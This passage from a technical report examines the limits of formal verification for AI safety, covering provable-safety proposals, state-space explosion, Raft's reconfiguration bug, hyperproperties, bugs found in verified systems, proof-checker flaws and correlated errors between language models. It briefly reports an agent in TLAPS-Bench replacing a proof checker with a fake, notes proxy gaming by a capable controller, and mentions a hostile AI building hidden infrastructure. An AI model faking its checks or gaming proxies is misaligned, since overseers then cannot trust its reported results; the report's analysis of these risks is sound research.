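Omohundro proposes protecting the targets. If each important server provably handles any input safely, nobody has to predict what an attacker will send. This approach is close to level 5 and is roughly the direction ARIA has taken. It suits firewalls, cryptography and access controls, whose designers can state what must never happen.

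It doesn't cover harm outside the protected systems. A commenter suggests that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and his long-term solution requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. That would take even wider agreement than the gatekeepers would, and Ammann has lowered her expectations for those.

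### Guarantees, estimates and opponents

Dickson reads the proposal as guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. A commenter he addresses as Agustin points out that the paper also allows limits on the probability of failure. Dickson replies that such limits are of little use for the worst threats, because a synthesizer with a 1% chance of making a bioweapon isn't safe, especially if people are trying to misuse it.

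Both are right about different systems. Knowing that the risk of a blackout is 0.23% is useful to a grid operator. For a catastrophe that must never happen, the acceptable risk has to be extremely small, so errors in the world model matter more than the risk calculated within it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid's model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong each day. Over a year, the guarantee falls to 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%. Shortening the periods between checks and monitoring whether the model still fits both help. But somebody has to estimate ε, and past records are a poor guide when an opponent is searching for the model's mistakes.

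Omohundro uses bridges to argue that formal rules can give lasting safety in the physical world. Engineers follow precise design rules, and their bridges rarely fall down. An AI system could attach a proof that its design follows the same rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Another commenter objects that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it fall.

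Omohundro accepts that today's rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and proposes to examine every action that a specified kind of adversary could take. That requires a formal model of how bridges fail, which is much more than a list of design rules. His original argument holds for honest designers of familiar structures, but nobody in the exchange shows that it extends to hostile designers.

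Dickson also predicted that AI would not help much with these problems until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought it would remain unable to do the modelling and specification. That prediction has failed for software, since coding agents now write formal models good enough to expose previously unknown bugs. It may still be right about biology and human behaviour.

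### Defining harm and deciding who defines it

Many specifications depend on the meaning of "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition under which an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the grid controller cuts power to one district for an hour to prevent a longer blackout across the whole town, when it could have cut power to another district instead. The controller harmed the district's residents if the default is uninterrupted power, but not if the default is the long blackout they would otherwise have had. The formula is precise, but its result depends on a default that somebody has to choose. The first thesis gives an example specification that compares the AI's actions with doing nothing, and by that comparison the residents weren't harmed either.

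Replacing harm with a proxy that is easier to measure can also let a controller meet the specification while still causing harm. If the specification counts only outages longer than a minute, the controller could save money by switching homes off for 59 seconds at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them, and they describe their own definition of harm as a starting point.

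Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One of his results is that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is less of a problem for certificates, because a program can quickly check a solution to an NP-complete problem once someone has found it. Omohundro also stresses that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Quick checking and verifiable design don't resolve disagreements about what the system should do.

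The town's residents might well disagree about which district should lose power first, or whether avoiding a 1% blackout risk is worth the cost. Ammann wants methods that let the people affected deliberate about such choices, and ways of combining their preferences when they conflict or are only partly known. Her stated goal is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on social integration lists six teams from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and philosophy working on these questions. Under the first thesis, the groups that set the specifications would also decide whether a new system could go into use.

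## What verification cannot reach: size, expressiveness and unmodelled causes

Even if the town's residents had agreed which district loses power first, and a language model had written an accurate formal model of the grid, the check might never finish. A grid has many parts, and each one multiplies the number of states.

### How states multiply

A system of n components with k states each can have up to kⁿ states. Ten components with ten states each give up to 10 billion. A model checker that examines a million states a second needs almost three hours to check them all, more than a day with eleven components, and almost twelve days with twelve. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion. Usually only a fraction of the states are reachable, but their number tends to grow in the same way.

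Symmetry can shrink the problem. If the ten components are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which leaves 92,378 cases instead of the 10 billion. This reduction is lost if the components differ, for instance if servers settle a tied vote by comparing their ID numbers.

Abstraction merges states that make no difference to the property. If the property depends only on whether each of ten components is busy, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain. Abstraction can even make an infinite range finite. The website of the model checker PRISM describes a proof about a consensus protocol whose round numbers grow without bound. One of the techniques used in the proof, data type reduction, keeps the few values that a claim concerns and groups the rest together. Safety results carry over from the smaller formal model to the larger one only if the smaller model is an over-approximation,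 meaning that it allows every behaviour of the larger one. Specula's scenario models are not over-approximations.

Most people instead limit the check to a few servers, messages or crashes.

### What three servers show about five

Checking small systems finds most bugs. *Cutoff Bounds for Consensus Algorithms* (Marić, Sprenger and Basin, 2017) cites a study of 198 bug reports from distributed systems, in which three or fewer processes were enough to trigger 98% of the bugs. But no general method can determine from small systems whether larger ones are correct, even when a program can check each size separately.

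Some algorithms have a proven cutoff, a group size at which a successful check covers all sizes. Marić and colleagues prove one for a class of consensus algorithms in which processes act once they have received messages from more than a certain fraction of the group. If d is the lowest common denominator of these fractions, the cutoff is 2d + 1. An algorithm that waits for more than half the group has a cutoff of 5, and one that waits for more than two thirds has a cutoff of 7. Checking the first algorithm with five processes can therefore prove it correct for fifty, but checking it with three does not prove it correct for five. The result holds only if all processes run the same code and never send false messages, and the group's membership does not change.

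Raft lets the group change, and this once hid a serious bug. Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's designers, announced it on the protocol's mailing list as ongardie. His rule let a leader add or remove only one server at a time, so that majorities of the old and new groups would always share a server. Starting with servers 1 to 4, it fails like this:

1. Server 1, the leader, removes server 4. It writes the new group {1, 2, 3} in its own log and then loses contact.
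2. Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2.
3. Server 2 removes server 3 and copies the new group {1, 2, 4} to server 4. Two of the three members now have it, so the change is final.
4. Server 1 returns and wins an election with the votes of servers 1 and 3, a majority of {1, 2, 3}.
5. Server 1 copies its own log to the others and erases the final change.

Each new group overlaps with the original, but the two new groups don't have to overlap with each other, as will62794 (2024) explains in *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug*. Two majorities are guaranteed to share a server only if their sizes add up to more than the total number of servers. Here each majority has two members and there are four servers, so the majorities can be completely separate. If the group had started with three servers and each leader had removed one, each majority would still have had two members, but they would have had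 to share one.

All three counterexamples that Ongaro published start from four servers, so a model checker limited to three could not have found them. A student, Huanchen Zhang, found the bug by hand while formalizing the protocol for a class project. Ongaro's fix requires a new leader to commit an entry of its own before it changes the group.

Induction can cover every size, and language models are getting better at it when a program divides up the work. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for a protocol in which servers vote on whether to complete a transaction. It failed 44 times before time ran out. Claude often included a condition that an abort signal means somebody didn't vote yes, which is false if a server votes yes and then crashes.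 The counterexamples didn't show which condition was at fault.

Their system, IC3Syn, instead gives the language model a concrete state that leads to a violation and prompts it for a condition that excludes that state. A model checker tests each condition separately before the system keeps it. IC3Syn solved the same protocol in 171 seconds with two calls to the language model. It found invariants on small instances of 29 protocols, including MongoDB's version of Raft's group changes, and Cao and colleagues then proved in TLAPS that all of these invariants hold for any number of servers. These are protocol designs, not the code of running systems.

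### Properties of more than one run

A faster computer doesn't help if the language can't express the property. Wayne wrote an essay on this in September 2026, after Cherny's post about the Claude Agent SDK prompted claims that formal methods would solve the problem of AI-written software. He begins with concepts that have no formal definition in any language, such as "bird". Without that definition, nobody can prove that an app recognizes birds.

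Other properties can be expressed in TLA+, but only awkwardly. Its safety properties describe a single state or a single step, so they can't directly express "delete followed by undo restores the original", which spans two steps. The writer can add a variable that records the history, but then otherwise identical states count as different if their histories differ. If the variable kept the whole history, even the 14-state spinlock would have infinitely many states.

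TLA+ also has no direct way to express that something is possible, such as that a player can win a game, because its properties must hold in every run. One workaround is to claim that nobody ever wins, which TLC will refute if it finds a run where the player wins. This doesn't work for the property that the player can still win from every position, which computation tree logic (CTL) can express. The time needed to check a CTL formula grows only in proportion to the number of states.

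Comparing runs takes more computation. Wayne's example is a phone whose energy-saving mode should never use more power than its regular mode. Suppose the same series of taps uses 5 units in regular mode and 6 in energy-saving mode. The two runs violate the requirement only when taken together. Properties of this kind are called hyperproperties, and they include many security requirements. For instance, showing that outsiders can't learn a secret requires comparing runs that differ only in the secret.

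A writer can sometimes put two copies of the system into one formal model, give both the same taps and compare their power use in an ordinary invariant. But this can square the number of states, so 10¹⁰ could become 10²⁰. HyperLTL, a logic that can refer to several runs at once, can express more of the properties that compare runs. In the worst case, each switch in a formula between "for every run" and "there is a run" exponentially increases the computation needed to check it.

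Dantas and colleagues define the safety of an AI agent's plan as a formula in linear temporal logic, CTL or the probabilistic logic PCTL. None of these logics can compare two runs, so the definition cannot cover a requirement that an agent's public replies reveal nothing about a customer's private records.

Performance targets are usually statistical. "95% of requests get an answer within 5 milliseconds" can still be true if one request takes a minute, so no single run can refute it. PCTL can express the target, but someone has to supply a probability for every step, and the model checker then has to solve equations that cover the whole state space. Simulation avoids solving these equations. By a standard bound, about 18,400 random runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the system is. That is precise enough for a response-time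 target, but too coarse to measure the probability of a failure that happens once in a million runs.

A language model asked to write the response-time target in TLA+ might instead write the closest property that TLA+ allows, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. TLC could confirm this property even for a system that takes an hour to answer each request.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

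A proof also depends on things that nobody put in the formal model. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs of their code. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected one read from the network to return a whole request |
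| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

The bugs came from assumptions that didn't hold. None was in the protocols, and the researchers found no false proof. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one. When Verdi restarted and couldn't open its saved data, it continued as if none existed, so a temporary error could make a server start without anything it had saved. One crash occurred in code generated from the verified program. If a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't cover.

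The specification bug in IronFleet didn't affect users, because the program did detect duplicate requests. But when the researchers disabled this detection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug.

The most worrying bug was in the build tool. It stopped reading the prover's output too early, so after a crash it accepted any program as verified without a checked proof, even one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's own download triggered the bug because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

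Verification still served its purpose. In one year, users and developers of four unverified systems, including etcd and ZooKeeper, reported 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing totals, because those systems are larger and have many more users. They propose testing the assumptions directly, with a program that duplicates messages, interrupts disk writes and deliberately crashes the prover. The program can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

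Software that AI agents have verified shows the same pattern. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on the blog kirancodes, describes how its author removed the proofs and documentation and had Claude attack the code. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

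One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It holds this sum in 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far more data than the 23 reserved bytes can hold. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. It uses the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

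The proof checker can be faulty too. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a bug fixed in July let a malicious program get any false statement accepted as proved. Nanoda, an independent checker, had a different bug instead, and a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used another Lean bug to get a tiny fake proof of the theorem accepted. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such bugs. But one of the agents in TLAPS-Bench replaced the proof checker with a fake, and an agent like that might look for these bugs.

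### A lock that opens by itself

All these programs run on hardware, which Fonseca and colleagues also count among a proof's assumptions. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of a chip can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2015, researchers at Google used it to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer.

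Suppose thread 1 holds the spinlock, and the bit that records this flips from taken to free. Thread 2 then takes the lock as well. The code and the proof are both correct, but the proof does not cover this failure because the formal model has no action in which the lock changes by itself.

Adding a bit flip to the model is easy, and TLC would then find a violation in five steps. But it would find one in almost any program, because few programs can survive arbitrary changes to their memory. The model's writer has to decide how many flips to allow, for example one at a time if the memory can correct single errors. Checking whether a real chip stays within that limit requires measurement.

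### When there is nothing to compare with

Researchers found the errors described in this report by comparing the formal model with a reference, such as a running program, a simulator or an expert's version. Someone who formalizes a new domain may have none of these.

An expert can read the formal model to look for errors that verification cannot catch, but people find it easier to judge what is on the page than to notice what is missing. Fonseca and colleagues write that they did not at first notice that IronFleet's specification permitted duplicates. A language model is not a safe replacement for the expert. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

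It often works better to show people what follows from the formal model. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value. People who can't read the specification can still see that this is wrong. The method depends on someone choosing a revealing consequence, and the researchers recommend giving that job to people who didn't write the specification. People also need to know the right answer, which they may not if the domain is new to them too.

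Another option is to have a second language model formalize the domain independently and compare the results. A difference shows that at least one version is wrong or that the source text is ambiguous. Agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose each language model makes a particular error with probability p = 10%, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Both make it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

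If the errors are independent, the two both make the error 1% of the time, and a result they agree on is wrong 1.2% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, these figures rise to 5.5% and 6%, so the second opinion removes less than half of the risk.

Errors correlate across separately written programs, whether people or machines write them. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using coding agents from several companies and three programming languages. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

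Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They were supposed to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The programs applied a standard textbook formula to the wrong question, much as Claude wrote textbook Raft for etcd.

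Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. Voting removes errors that only one program makes, but not errors that two of the three share.

Using different language models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one language model had written all five. The choice of language model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

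Language models from different developers can still make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 language models by how well a program could compress their answers together, since text with shared patterns compresses better. They also counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing models that differ by this measure could roughly halve the overlap in errors, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

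This is probably because language models are trained on much of the same text, so they share standard examples and gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so more accurate models may not give more independent second opinions. These studies measured programs and exam answers, but there is little reason to expect formal models to be different, since a misleading sentence in the source text misleads every language model given it.

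Prediction is the best substitute because it checks the formal model against the world. Someone uses the model to predict a new observation, writes the prediction down and then makes the observation. The test is informative only if a wrong model would probably fail it. Testing the car's assumed braking, for example, would require an emergency stop.

Asking other language models whether a prediction is plausible doesn't count as an observation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

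Successful predictions, like the test games, limit errors only under the sampled conditions. People cannot learn from observation what Dana's employer meant by "a year's service", so someone has to decide. Nobody will cause a reactor meltdown or a national blackout to test a formal model, so confidence in its predictions about such events has to come from observing failures small enough to tolerate.
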